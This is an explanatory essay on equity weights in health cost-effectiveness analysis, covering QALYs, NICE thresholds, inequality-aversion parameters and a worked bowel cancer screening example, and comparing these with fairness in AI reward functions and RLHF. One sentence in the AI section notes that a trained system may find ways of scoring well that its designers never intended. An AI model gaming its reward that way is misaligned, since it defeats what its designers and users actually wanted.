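# Equity weights in health economics as a precedent for fairness in AI objectives

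## What is cost-effectiveness analysis, and what does it leave out about fairness?

Equity weights are multipliers that make a health gain count for more or less depending on who receives it. Health economists have argued for decades over whether public health systems should include these weights in the figures they use to decide what to fund, or calculate the total health gain first and consider fairness separately. Designers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a similar choice when they set the score that a system learns to maximise, because that score often combines effects on many people. The health debate is older and has produced methods, survey evidence and official decisions.

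Cost-effectiveness analysis compares the costs and effects of one course of action with those of an alternative, which may be doing nothing. A health service with a fixed budget needs a comparison like this because money it spends on one group of patients cannot be spent on others.

### Health and its price

Economists usually measure health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is one year of life in full health, or an equivalent combination of length and quality of life. *Quality-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs) in healthcare decision making* (Assefa, Feng and Mihaylova, 2026), a briefing published by the UK Parliament's science office, POST, describes how the measure works in England, where the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which treatments the National Health Service (NHS) should fund. Patients rate themselves on mobility, self-care, usual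 activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A formula then combines the five ratings into one score, using the values that members of the public give to different states of health. Full health scores 1, being dead scores 0, and states that the public considers worse than death score below 0.

Take an invented case. Without a new drug, a patient would live four more years at a quality of 0.5, which makes 2 QALYs. With the drug, the patient would live five years at 0.8, which makes 4. The drug gains 2 QALYs, and if it costs £40,000 more than existing care, its cost per QALY is £20,000. (Real analyses also discount future costs and benefits, which the example ignores.)

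Whether £20,000 per QALY is good value depends on the cost-effectiveness threshold, the most a health system will normally pay for one extra QALY. For most of NICE's history the threshold was £20,000 to £30,000. In 2026 the government raised it to between £25,000 and £35,000 for NICE's technology appraisals, which cover new medicines. The invented drug passes because £20,000 is below the new range.

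A drug can pass the threshold and still leave the population less healthy. The £40,000 would have bought health somewhere else in the system, and the health lost there is the drug's health opportunity cost. Net health benefit subtracts that loss from the gain:

net health benefit = QALYs gained − (extra cost ÷ cost of producing one QALY elsewhere)

If the NHS needs £25,000 to produce a QALY elsewhere, the drug displaces 1.6 QALYs and the net benefit is 0.4 QALYs. If the NHS needs only £15,000, the drug displaces 2.67 QALYs and the population ends up 0.67 QALYs worse off. Comparing the drug's cost per QALY with a threshold gives the same answer as this subtraction only if the threshold equals the real cost of producing health elsewhere. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* points out that a threshold a government sets as policy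 may not equal that cost.

In *Population-health impact of new drugs*, Naci, Murphy and colleagues (2024) estimated that 183 drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020 gained patients 3.75 million QALYs at an extra cost of £75.1 billion. At £15,000 per QALY, the figure the UK health department uses, the same money would have produced about 5 million QALYs in existing services, so the drugs caused a net loss of 1.25 million QALYs.

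AHE Blog's *There is no evidence that NICE approvals cause harm* (2025) objects that this method assumes the harm, because it counts any drug approved at more than £15,000 per QALY as damaging. Whether the method finds a net loss does depend on that figure. Dividing the £75.1 billion by the 3.75 million QALYs gives about £20,000, and the loss disappears if the NHS needs more than that to produce a QALY. The estimates collected in *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* range from £5,000 to £18,317, and all of them imply a net loss. A net loss therefore looks likely, but it isn't firmly established, because one core group of authors produced the estimates and changed its approach along the way.

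### Equal weights are a rule about distribution

A standard analysis gives everyone's QALYs the same value in the total. Cookson, Mirelman and colleagues (2016), in *Fairer Decisions, Better Health for All*, argue that this seemingly neutral choice is itself an equity principle, namely that each unit of health has the same value whoever obtains it. In terms of equity weights, everybody has a weight of 1.

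The equal-weight rule takes no account of existing inequality in health. Cookson and colleagues divided the population of England into fifths by predicted health, using only sex and socioeconomic status. In 2011 the least healthy fifth could expect 64.7 years of healthy life at birth and the healthiest fifth 75.6. Suppose a health service can give 100 QALYs to the first group or 101 to the second. Under the equal-weight rule, it should choose the second. A decision maker who accepts that result also accepts that the gap of about eleven years should have no bearing on the choice.

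Writers on the subject disagree about what to call the rule. *The application of the QALY measure*, a review of how QALYs treat older people, describes the rule as more egalitarian than utilitarian. Cookson, Mirelman and colleagues (2017), in *Using Cost-Effectiveness Analysis to Address Health Equity Concerns*, call it quasi-utilitarian. The disagreement arises because the rule gives equal weight to each QALY rather than to each person, so a patient who stands to gain ten QALYs has ten times the claim of a patient who stands to gain one.

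Other judgements enter through technical choices that few readers of an analysis would notice. For example, if an analyst includes the value of lost work among the costs, treatments that extend the lives of high earners become more cost-effective, and treatments for frail older people become less so.

### Four different complaints

People find the equal-weight rule unfair for different reasons. *Guidance on priority setting in health care (GPS-Health)* (Norheim, Baltussen and colleagues, 2014), a project that the World Health Organization initiated, lists ten considerations that cost-effectiveness analysis does not adequately capture. Some involve money and family life, such as whether a treatment saves a household from ruinous bills. Four concerns dominate the argument over weights, and they often favour different patients.

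Severity of illness means how badly off patients are now, or will be without treatment. Norheim and colleagues cite many studies in which the public placed a high value on treating severe conditions, even when the treatment was comparatively ineffective.

Lifetime health also includes the health a person has already had. According to the "fair innings" argument, everyone should have an equal chance of a life of normal length and quality, so a gain to someone young matters more than the same gain to someone who has already had seventy good years. This can conflict with a concern for severity. An eighty-year-old with a sudden, grave illness has a stronger claim based on severity than a thirty-year-old with a moderate disability since birth, but a weaker claim based on lifetime health.

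Concerns about social disadvantage focus on groups rather than individual patients, and on differences in health by income, education, ethnicity or place. Norheim and colleagues describe a survey that asked 449 Swedish county politicians about a case in which blue-collar workers died of heart attacks at a rate 50% higher than white-collar workers. The politicians were willing to prevent 15 fewer of every 100 preventable deaths to reduce the inequality. It is harder to decide which differences are unfair. Many people consider a health gap more unfair if it comes from childhood circumstances than if it comes from adult choices, and an analyst needs both a causal account and a moral one to separate the two.

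The last concern is equal treatment of individuals. Nielsen (2025), in *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination*, imagines a health service that can save only one of two groups of ten people. One person in group A has a disability, and five people in group B do. Treatment gives a person without a disability twenty more years, and a person with one fifteen more years at a quality of 0.8. Group A would gain 192 QALYs and group B 160, so the rule favours A purely because fewer of its members are disabled. Shorter lives account for 20 of the 32 QALYs of difference, and the lower quality score accounts for the other 12. Nielsen thinks it is easier to defend counting the shorter lives than counting the lower quality. The philosopher John Harris would accept neither. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex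 Ethics* describes his view that people who equally want to go on living have lives of equal value, whatever the length or quality of those lives.

Nielsen concedes that agencies rarely calculate this way. They normally compare two treatments for the same condition, use average scores and then offer an approved treatment to every type of patient. The example is therefore an objection to maximising QALYs as a principle, more than to NICE's usual practice. It also shows a limit of the changes economists have proposed, because Cookson and colleagues (2017) list non-discrimination among the issues that their methods do not address.

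### Three ways to bring fairness in

Improving total health often improves fairness too. Vaccination is the usual example, because it produces a lot of health for its cost and most helps poor communities at high risk of infection. In *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Comes of Age*, Cookson, Griffin and colleagues (2021) discuss a review of 54 studies, of which 78% found that a programme improved equity and 6% found that it worsened it. They suspect that these results are too favourable, because researchers may choose programmes they expect to look good and may track who benefits without asking who bears the opportunity cost.

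Cookson and colleagues (2016) distinguish three ways of using cost-effectiveness analysis to address equity. One of them, equity impact analysis, reports who gains and who loses, and by how much. Premji, Walker and colleagues did this in *Population Health and Health Inequality Impacts* (2025) for an English programme that invites men at 65 to be scanned for a dangerous swelling of the main artery. The programme produces a net gain of 317 QALYs, which is all a conventional analysis would have reported. But the fifth of the population living in the most deprived areas loses 106. Fewer men there live to 65, and fewer of those invited attend, so the group gains only 244 QALYs from the scans. It also depends more than other groups on the services the money would otherwise have paid for, and loses 350 QALYs because the money goes to scans instead.

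In equity constraint analysis, an option must meet a fairness condition to be acceptable, and the analyst calculates how much health is lost by imposing that condition. Cookson and colleagues (2017) illustrate this with a study of HIV treatment in South Africa by Cleary and colleagues, who examined a requirement to treat all eligible patients or none. With a budget of $6 billion to $8 billion, the requirement led to no antiretroviral treatment, although treating some patients would have produced more health. This is close to what philosophers call levelling down, reducing inequality by making the better off worse off without helping anyone else.

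Equity weighting analysis puts a value on fairness so that an analyst can weigh it against total health. The analyst can set a weight directly for a named group, or derive weights for each group from an inequality aversion parameter, a number for how much total health society would give up for a more equal distribution. Premji and colleagues found that the scanning programme stayed worthwhile at a parameter of 3.5, their estimate for England, and would stop being worthwhile at about 10. Cookson and colleagues recommend weights mainly for this kind of test, not as a formula for making the decision. The test shows a committee how strongly it must care about inequality before its decision should change.

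The 2017 article groups constraints and weights together as "trade-off analysis" because both quantify the conflict between fairness and total health. Impact analysis leaves it entirely to readers of the results to weigh fairness against total health.

### The corresponding terms in AI

Many AI systems learn through reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. The reward function is the rule that assigns the score. Training produces a policy, the rule the system then uses to choose what to do in each situation. The policy may differ from what the reward function was meant to produce, because the system may find ways of scoring well that its designers never intended. After training, the policy normally runs without a reward function to correct it.

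An evaluation score is a number that people use to judge or compare finished systems, such as the share of medical questions a chatbot answers correctly. It may or may not have been used to train them. Developers can publish many such scores side by side, including one for each group of users. But a standard reward function must produce a single number for each piece of behaviour, however many considerations went into it.

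Much of the reward used to train chatbots comes from people's opinions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. The larger the gap between two answers' scores, the more likely people are predicted to prefer the higher-scoring one. Developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. The reward model thus combines the choices of many people, who may disagree, into one score.

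An AI designer who worries about fairness has options that resemble the three in health economics. The designer can report evaluation scores for each group, which is a form of impact analysis. They can impose a parity constraint, which requires some rate, such as errors or approvals, to be equal across groups. Or they can give some people's outcomes more weight in the reward itself. In both fields, the choice is between building fairness into a single number and having somebody weigh several considerations.

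## How do equity weights turn a concern for fairness into a number?

An equity-weighted analysis multiplies each group's QALYs by that group's weight before adding them up:

weighted total = (weight of group 1 × its QALYs) + (weight of group 2 × its QALYs) + …

Health economists can set equity weights directly for named groups, such as children or people with a terminal illness. They can also derive weights from a social welfare function, a rule that scores or ranks distributions of outcomes across people. The analyst supplies each group's level of health and an inequality aversion parameter, and the function implies how much a QALY to each group should count.

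NICE in effect introduced a direct weight in 2009, when it relaxed its threshold for some life-extending treatments for patients who normally had less than two years to live. Round and Paulden (2017), in *Incorporating equity in economic evaluations*, put the relaxed threshold at about £50,000 per QALY. Compared with the £20,000 lower limit of the usual range, this gave a QALY at the end of life 2.5 times the weight of a QALY elsewhere.

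A direct weight can also apply to costs. Ong, Kelaher and colleagues proposed one for Indigenous Australians in *A cost-based equity weight for use in the economic evaluation* (2009). If a programme costs 1.5 times as much through Indigenous health services as through mainstream ones, the analyst divides the Indigenous services' cost by 1.5 before comparing the two. Ong and colleagues define fairness as access to suitable care, and they point out that one cannot tell from the size of a health gap how much it would cost to close.

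### Why economists wanted weights

In the late 1980s several philosophers, including John Harris, accused the QALY approach of ignoring fairness. The economist Adam Wagstaff addressed the dispute in a 1991 paper, later reprinted as *Health care* (1994). The complaints had continued despite reassurances from the QALY's supporters, and Wagstaff suspected that one side had misunderstood the other. He wanted to establish what idea of fairness the QALY approach already contained and how a decision maker could trade fairness against total health. Bleichrodt (1997) recounts in *Health utility indices and equity considerations* that Wagstaff proposed using the social welfare function behind an inequality index that Anthony Atkinson had published in 1970. Wagstaff did not explain how to find the function's parameters by experiment.

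Bleichrodt shows why a function that gives priority to the badly off needs more information than an ordinary analysis. An unweighted sum requires only the changes in people's health, because each person's starting level cancels out when the analyst subtracts one option from another. To identify who is badly off, the analyst must also be able to compare levels of health between people.

Alan Williams, a health economist at the University of York, came to equity weights through another of Harris's objections, known as double jeopardy. Oliver (2009), in *An explorative study of "preferred" health care decision rules*, illustrates it with two men who need the same liver transplant, one of them blind since birth. A service that maximises QALYs would choose the sighted man because his quality-of-life score is higher, so the blind man would suffer a second disadvantage because of the first.

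Williams's remedy, which he published in 1997, was a version of the fair innings argument. Harris had counted years of life, but Williams counted QALYs, and he put a fair innings at 61 QALYs for men in the UK. Oliver gives his weight as:

weight = (fair innings ÷ expected lifetime QALYs)^(1 + r)

Here r measures aversion to inequality. Men in the professional classes could expect a lifetime total of 65.8 QALYs at birth, 67.6 at age 60 and 73.9 at age 80. If r is zero, these men's weight falls from 0.93 at birth to 0.90 at 60 and 0.83 at 80.

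In *How economics could extend the scope of ethical discourse*, Williams (2001) complained that ethical debates usually end with a statement that a balance has to be struck. He wanted numerical weights because officials can use the same list of principles to justify almost any decision, and he thought citizens were entitled to know how much weight each principle had received. He also argued that an agency with a duty to reduce health inequality cannot value every year of life equally without abandoning that duty. He proposed asking the public how much health it would give up for more equality, and adopting the median person's view.

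Erik Nord, a Norwegian health economist, was more concerned with a patient's current condition. *Incorporating societal concerns for fairness in numerical valuations of health programmes* (Nord, Pinto-Prades and colleagues, 1999) distinguishes a treatment's value to the patient from the value society places on providing it. Nord and his colleagues wanted the social value to reflect the severity of an illness and people's reluctance to penalise patients who can gain less from treatment. Nord calls this approach cost-value analysis.

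One version changes the scores that analysts give to health states. Nord (2005), in *Some Ethical Corrections to Valuing Health Programs*, supposes that blindness scores 0.4 on the ordinary scale and very poor eyesight scores 0.8, then gives them illustrative social values of 0.7 and 0.95. Dividing each improvement's new value by its old value gives the implied weight.

| Improvement | Ordinary value | Nord's social value | Implied weight |
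|---|---|---|---|
| Very poor eyesight to full health | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Blindness to full health | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Blindness to very poor eyesight | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Preventing death, with full health afterwards | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Curing blindness is worth three times as much as curing poor eyesight on the ordinary scale, and six times as much on Nord's. A complete cure for blindness is worth 1.5 times as much as a partial one on the ordinary scale, but only 1.2 times as much on Nord's. Patients whom medicine can help only partly therefore lose less priority on Nord's scale.

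For treatments that extend life, Nord suggests counting every year gained as a full year, provided the patient wants it. This would remove the part of the gap in Nielsen's example that came from lower quality scores, but not the part that came from shorter lives. The economist Magnus Johannesson objected that the rule can override a patient's own preference for a shorter life in better health. Nord agrees, but replies that people may choose differently for themselves than when deciding how a society should share out its care.

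Nord and Williams disagreed about old age. Williams accepted that his argument might justify discriminating against older people even more than maximising QALYs does. Nord thinks this is arguably fair for treatments that extend life beyond 75 or 80, but not for treatments that relieve suffering. He writes that people in Norway and Sweden broadly agree that the old have the same right to pain relief as the young. A single age weight conflicts with that view because it reduces the value of older people's QALYs whether they come from longer life or less pain. In *A flexible formula for incorporating distributive concerns into cost-effectiveness analyses*, Haaland, Lindemark and Johansson (2019) defend the use of lifetime health by pointing out that sharing out health gains evenly may still leave people with very unequal lives.

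### From a distribution to a single figure

Wagstaff's suggestion became practical once economists had estimates of lifetime health for different social groups. *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Asaria, Griffin and Cookson, 2015) uses two social welfare functions, one from Atkinson and one from Serge-Christophe Kolm. Each gives an equally distributed equivalent (EDE), the level of health that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution.

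Atkinson: EDE = [(1/n) × Σ hᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

Kolm: EDE = −(1/α) × log[(1/n) × Σ e^(−αhᵢ)]

In both formulas, n is the number of people, hᵢ is the health of person i, and Σ means the sum over everyone. Asaria and colleagues measure health as quality-adjusted life expectancy at birth, the number of QALYs a person in a given group can expect over a lifetime. The inequality aversion parameter is ε (epsilon) in Atkinson's function and α (alpha) in Kolm's.

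If ε is 7, Atkinson's formula raises each person's health to the power of −6, averages the results, and then reverses the power to return to QALYs. The negative power turns low levels of health into large numbers, so the least healthy people dominate the average. When ε is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the geometric mean, which the formula approaches as ε gets closer to 1. Ranking options by the geometric mean is the same as ranking them by the product of everyone's lifetime QALYs. *A Normative Foundation for Equity-sensitive Health Evaluation* gives an ethical justification for a product rule of this kind.

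In a study of bowel cancer screening, men in the least and most deprived areas had expected lifetime QALYs of 72.20 and 60.24. If the two groups were the same size, their average would be 66.22. With ε at 7, the EDE is 64.42, so someone with that degree of aversion to inequality would accept an average loss of 1.80 QALYs per person if it made the two groups equal.

The choice between Atkinson's and Kolm's functions depends on whether inequality should be measured in relative or absolute terms. Atkinson's function measures relative inequality, which stays the same when everyone's health changes by the same percentage. Kolm's measures absolute inequality, which stays the same when everyone gains or loses the same number of QALYs. Suppose one group expects 60 QALYs and another 72. If both gain 10%, they have 66 and 79.2, so the ratio between them is still 1.2 but the gap has grown from 12 QALYs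 to 13.2. If both gain 6 QALYs instead, the gap is still 12 but the ratio falls to about 1.18, so relative inequality falls while absolute inequality is unchanged.

When the inequality aversion parameter is zero, both functions give the ordinary average. For a population of fixed size, ranking options by average health is the same as ranking them by total health, so conventional cost-effectiveness analysis is a special case. McNamara et al. (2021) call this an additive social welfare function. As the parameter rises towards infinity, the EDE falls towards the health of the worst-off person. At that limit, no gain to anyone else can make up for any loss to the worst off. Philosophers call this rule maximin.

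Neither function rewards levelling down, although an index that measured only inequality would. If the healthier group became sicker, the EDE would fall, because everyone's health has some positive weight at any finite parameter value.

### How much one QALY counts

To find the weights in Atkinson's function, an economist asks how much the EDE rises when one person gains a small amount of health. Differentiating the formula gives:

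change in EDE per unit of person i's health = (1/n) × EDE^ε × hᵢ^(−ε)

The number of people and the EDE are the same whoever receives the gain. The weight is therefore proportional to hᵢ^(−ε), the person's own health raised to the power of minus epsilon. To compare two groups, divide one weight by the other:

value of a QALY to the worse-off group ÷ value of a QALY to the better-off group = (better-off group's health ÷ worse-off group's health)^ε

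For the two groups of men, 72.20 divided by 60.24 is about 1.2, and ε is the number of times this ratio multiplies itself.

| ε | EDE | Average loss acceptable for full equality | QALYs to the better-off group that equal one to the worse-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.22 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 65.95 | 0.27 | 1.2 |
| 3.5 | 65.28 | 0.94 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 64.42 | 1.80 | 3.6 |
| 10.95 | 63.60 | 2.62 | 7.3 |

Premji and colleagues used the estimate of 3.5 for England, and the 10.95 comes from an earlier survey of the English public. Moving from the lower value to the higher one raises the weight from about 2 to more than 7, even though the groups differ in lifetime health by only a fifth. Few readers could tell from the parameter alone how strong a preference it represents. Asaria and colleagues recommend translating it into the average loss in the third column, which a committee can more easily accept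 or reject.

Williams's weight is proportional to lifetime health raised to the power of −(1 + r), which is Atkinson's weight with ε equal to 1 + r. The fair innings of 61 QALYs cancels out when an analyst compares two patients, so changing it would not alter which of them has priority. Setting r at zero, as in the age weights above, still assumes some aversion to inequality, because everyone's weight is equal only when r is −1.

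Kolm's weights are proportional to e^(−αh), so they depend on the gap between the groups instead of the ratio. The same survey of the English public gave an α of about 0.15. With a gap of 11.96 QALYs, a QALY to the worse-off group counts 6.0 times as much as one to the better-off group, compared with 7.3 times under Atkinson's function.

These weights apply only to small changes in health, and they shift as the groups' health does. If the worse-off group rose from 60.24 to 65 QALYs while the other stayed at 72.20, its weight at an ε of 10.95 would fall from 7.3 to 3.2. A direct weight of 7.3 would stay the same until somebody revised it, even after the gap had closed. But direct weights can cover considerations that a figure for lifetime health leaves out, such as whether a patient is close to death.

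### When one patient has several claims

A patient may qualify for extra weight on more than one ground. An analyst with separate weights of 2 for severity, 1.5 for youth and 1.2 for deprivation could multiply them and count each QALY for a terminally ill child in a poor area as 3.6. Multiplying is justified only if the three considerations are independent, and here they overlap. An illness that kills in childhood is severe partly because it takes away most of a life, which is also a reason to give priority to the young. If the people who chose the severity weight had that loss in mind, applying the age weight as well counts it twice.

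Derived weights avoid some of this double counting because a single figure for lifetime health already reflects early death, long illness and the effects of deprivation. The double counting returns if the analyst then adds a separate weight for severity.

The University of Sheffield's *QALY weighting* challenges researchers' long-held assumption that good equity weights can simply be applied after calculating the cost per QALY. Round and Paulden explain that multiplying separate weights can give a result that is too high or too low. For example, no theory predicts whether the right weight for a dying child is higher or lower than the weight for children multiplied by the weight for dying patients, so researchers have to ask people about the combination.

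Round and Paulden cite a review of 64 studies of public preferences, of which 22 estimated weights and only three estimated them for several characteristics together. Two of the three came from one project, whose researchers asked people about four characteristics and found mostly small weights. In the third, researchers asked about two, the ages at which people fell ill and died, and found fairly large weights. Round and Paulden take this as support for the view that the characteristics interact. But the researchers also used different methods, so the number of characteristics may not explain the difference.

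Round and Paulden's solution is the multi-attribute equity state, which would describe a patient by every characteristic that matters for fairness, for example "child, terminal illness, deprived area". It copies the way economists score health, where the public values a whole description of someone's condition rather than each symptom separately. Members of the public would compare complete equity states, and the analyst would look up one weight for each patient instead of multiplying several. A patient with none of the chosen characteristics would have a weight of 1.

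This removes the double counting but requires a much larger survey, since four characteristics with three levels each produce 81 states. Somebody also has to choose the characteristics, which Round and Paulden acknowledge is difficult. Everyone has an age, a sex and an ethnicity, so no patient is an obvious neutral reference, and using some of these characteristics could break anti-discrimination law.

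A correct weight for each patient is still not enough if the analyst applies it only to those who gain. In Round and Paulden's example, a health service approves a treatment at £50,000 per QALY because it gives patients with a certain illness a weight of 2.5. Producing a QALY elsewhere costs £20,000, so each QALY from the treatment displaces 2.5 others. If the patients who lose those 2.5 QALYs have the same illness, the service has sacrificed 2.5 QALYs to gain one for people with an identical claim. Round and Paulden therefore apply the weight, λ (lambda), to both sides and approve a treatment only if:

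λ × (QALYs gained − QALYs lost by patients with the special claim) + (QALYs gained − QALYs lost by everyone else) > 0

Suppose 1 of the 2.5 displaced QALYs belongs to someone with the same illness. That loss cancels the gain, leaving a loss of 1.5 QALYs among other patients, so the treatment fails. If all the losses fall on other patients, the sum is zero, so the treatment breaks even.

Raising a threshold also has different effects from weighting QALYs. A treatment that costs more than existing care and produces less health in total fails at any threshold, but it can pass with weighted QALYs if the patients who gain have a stronger claim than those who lose.

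Health services usually know who will receive a new treatment but not who will lose care to fund it. Round and Paulden regard this as the greatest obstacle to any system of weights. A social welfare function does not remove this obstacle, because the analyst must still estimate how the lost care changes each group's health before calculating the equally distributed equivalent (EDE).

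## How does a distributional cost-effectiveness analysis reach a verdict?

Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis (DCEA) estimates a programme's total effect on health and who gains or loses. The analyst first models how much health each social group would have under each option. They then compare the resulting distributions, starting with tests that almost anyone who wants more health and less inequality would accept. They need an inequality aversion parameter only if those tests don't narrow the choice to one option.

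*Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis of health care programmes* (Asaria, Griffin and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates the method on the NHS bowel cancer screening programme in England. Every two years the NHS posts people aged 60 to 74 a kit for sending stool samples to a laboratory. It invites those who test positive to a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Among the first 2.6 million people invited to screening, 61% of those in the least deprived areas took the test, compared with 35% in the most deprived. Screening could therefore improve health in every group while widening the gap between them.

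Asaria and colleagues compared four options for the NHS: no screening, the standard programme, and the standard programme with either a universal or a targeted reminder letter. The universal reminder would go to everyone, cost £3.50 per person and raise uptake by 6 percentage points. The targeted reminder would go to about half of those invited, those living in the poorest 40% of areas or in areas with the most residents from the Indian subcontinent. It would consist of a personal letter from the family doctor and an information pack, cost £7 per person and raise uptake among recipients by 12 points. The researchers took these figures from studies of similar letters. They gave the two reminders similar total costs and similar effects on total uptake so that the main difference would be who benefited.

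### From test kits to QALYs

The analysis starts with everyone's health before any screening. It has to cover the whole population, because people who are never screened can still lose care when the NHS spends money on screening. Asaria and colleagues divided the population into 20 groups by sex, five levels of area deprivation and two levels of ethnic diversity. Quality-adjusted life expectancy at birth ranged from 60.22 QALYs for men in the most deprived areas to 74.84 for women in the least deprived. National statistics had no matching measure of ethnic diversity, so the researchers assumed diversity made no difference to baseline health.

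They next estimated how many people in each group would take the test. In a pilot of the programme, the odds of taking it in the most deprived areas were 0.37 times the odds in the least deprived, after adjustment for age, sex and ethnic diversity. The odds are the chance that someone takes the test divided by the chance that they don't. Among men in the less diverse areas, for example, uptake was 66% in the least deprived places, which gives odds of 0.66 ÷ 0.34, or 1.94. Multiplying by 0.37 gives odds of 0.72 in the most deprived places, or an uptake of 42%.

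The researchers put these rates into an existing model of bowel cancer, which simulates the lives of a million people from age 30 until death. They also let quality of life and deaths from other causes differ between groups. They assumed that bowel cancer itself was equally common and equally severe in every group, which the limited evidence broadly supported.

Screening also costs money that could have produced health elsewhere. In their tutorial on the method, Asaria and colleagues put the extra cost of standard screening at £72 million over the cohort's lifetime. At £20,000 per QALY, that is 3,600 QALYs of lost health. They divided this loss equally among everyone, so a group with 10% of the population lost 360 QALYs, which they subtracted from the group's gain from screening.

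The table gives the results per million people, compared with no screening. The last column is the gap in lifetime health between the healthiest and least healthy fifths of the population, which is 10.986 QALYs without screening.

| Option | Extra cost | QALYs gained | QALYs lost elsewhere | Net QALYs | Gap between fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard screening | £72.1m | 43,976 | 3,604 | 40,372 | 11.031 |
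| Targeted reminder | £122.1m | 47,688 | 6,107 | 41,581 | 11.027 |
| Universal reminder | £106.5m | 47,966 | 5,324 | 42,642 | 11.033 |

All three forms of screening widen the health gap. Healthier groups are more likely to take the test, and they gain more from each cancer caught early because someone who survives bowel cancer in a prosperous area can expect more years of good health.

The universal reminder letter produces 1,061 more net QALYs than the targeted one, but the targeted one leaves a smaller gap, and the rest of the analysis has to resolve this conflict. Both differences are tiny per person. The universal letter adds an average of about nine more hours of full health over a lifetime, while the targeted letter narrows an eleven-year gap by about two days. Most of the universal letter's lead comes from its lower cost rather than from cancers caught. The researchers meant the two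 letters to cost about the same, but the model's total for the targeted option is £15.7 million higher, which accounts for about 780 of the 1,061 QALYs.

### Which differences are unfair?

Women in the study can expect about 2.7 more QALYs than men in similar areas. If a decision maker doesn't think this is unfair, or doesn't think a screening programme should correct it, the analyst can remove the difference before measuring inequality. To do this, Asaria and colleagues use a regression to predict each group's health as if everyone were male. A woman in one of the least deprived areas then counts as having 72.20 QALYs instead of 74.91, while the differences between rich and poor areas remain.

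Each of the three characteristics can be judged a fair or an unfair source of inequality, which gives eight combinations. The main analysis treated all three as unfair. When the researchers tried the other seven combinations, only the judgement about deprivation changed the result. The universal reminder wins at every level of inequality aversion they tested if differences between rich and poor areas are judged fair, but the targeted reminder wins at high levels of aversion if those differences are judged unfair, whatever one thinks about sex and ethnicity.

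The result for ethnicity deserves little weight, and better data might have changed the verdict. The researchers had to assume that ethnic diversity made no difference to baseline health, so the model contained almost no ethnic inequality for a decision maker to object to.

### Options that almost everyone can reject

Some options can be ruled out without deciding how much inequality matters. The simplest test rules out an option if another would leave every group at least as healthy and at least one group healthier. The universal reminder rules out both standard screening and no screening on this test.

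A more general test uses a Lorenz curve. The analyst ranks people from least to most healthy and plots the share of total health held by the least healthy 10%, 20% and so on. Multiplying this curve by average health gives a generalised Lorenz curve, which reflects both the amount of health and how evenly people share it. If one option's curve is never below another's and is above it somewhere, the first option dominates. Anyone who values health gains to every person, and would rather give a small gain to someone less healthy than to someone healthier, should prefer the dominant option. This includes anyone who uses Atkinson's or Kolm's function with any positive level of inequality aversion.

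Both reminders dominate standard screening and no screening because the least healthy people gain too, even though healthier people gain more. On every inequality measure in the study, no screening is the most equal option and the universal reminder is the least equal. Asaria and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say it means that both reminders also distribute health more fairly than the options they dominate.

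The test cannot rank the two reminders because their curves cross. The targeted reminder's curve is higher among the least healthy groups, but the universal reminder's is higher once the whole population is counted.

### The point where the choice flips

To choose between the reminders, the researchers calculated the equally distributed equivalent (EDE) for each. Multiplying the difference by a million converts it to QALYs for the whole cohort. With no aversion to inequality, the universal reminder is better by about 1,060 QALYs. Its advantage falls to 930 when Atkinson's epsilon is 1 and to 70 when epsilon is 7. When epsilon is 30, it is worse by 1,950. The other reminder becomes the better choice at an epsilon of about 8 or, with Kolm's function, an alpha of about 0.12. Above those values, a decision maker would give up roughly 1,000 QALYs per million people for the more equal distribution.

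The public estimates of 10.95 and 0.15 are both above the switching points. *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* (Robson, Asaria and colleagues, 2016) therefore concluded that the NHS should choose the targeted reminder. The lower English estimate of 3.5 would favour the universal reminder instead.

Near the switching point, small errors in the model could matter more than the choice of parameter. A lead of 70 QALYs is less than 0.2% of the programme's net benefit. The researchers also assumed that each letter would raise uptake by the same number of percentage points in every group that received it. If it raised uptake by the same proportion instead, poorer areas would gain less because fewer people there already take the test, and the case for the targeted reminder would be weaker. Asaria and colleagues suggest testing this assumption but did not report the result.

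### Who pays for the programme?

The researchers assumed for convenience that the opportunity cost was shared equally, but had no evidence for this. They also tested two extremes, in which the whole loss fell on either the healthiest or the least healthy of the 20 groups. The table shows which option had the highest EDE in each case.

| Who loses the displaced care | Epsilon of 1 | Epsilon of 7 | Epsilon of 30 |
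|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | Universal reminder | Universal reminder | Targeted reminder |
| The healthiest group | Universal reminder | Targeted reminder | Targeted reminder |
| The least healthy group | Universal reminder | Standard screening | No screening |

At an epsilon of 7, a different option comes first under each assumption. The least healthy group, men in the most deprived and ethnically diverse areas, makes up about 2% of the population. If these men bore the whole cost of standard screening, each would lose about 0.18 QALYs, far more than they gain from being screened. When aversion to inequality is high, that loss outweighs the benefits to everyone else.

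No real health service would place the entire cost on one group, so these are outer limits, not forecasts. But the cost is unlikely to fall equally either. Cookson and colleagues point out that its distribution depends on how a government funds the programme. Cuts to other public services tend to hurt poorer people most. Under a progressive tax, richer people pay more, although the resulting health losses may be spread more evenly. A programme that seems to favour the poor can turn out to be neutral, or to harm them, once the analyst includes these losses.

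The verdict can also depend on how much health the same money would buy elsewhere. *Efficiency and equity of community-based falls prevention pathways* compares several ways of preventing falls among older people. At £20,000 per QALY, the same strategy was best at every level of inequality aversion, but at £30,000 a different strategy became best once aversion was high.

### The equity-efficiency plane

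Analysts often present results on a chart that Cookson and colleagues call the equity-efficiency impact plane. The vertical axis shows how much an option changes total health after opportunity costs, and the horizontal axis shows how much it improves equity. The option it is compared with is at the centre.

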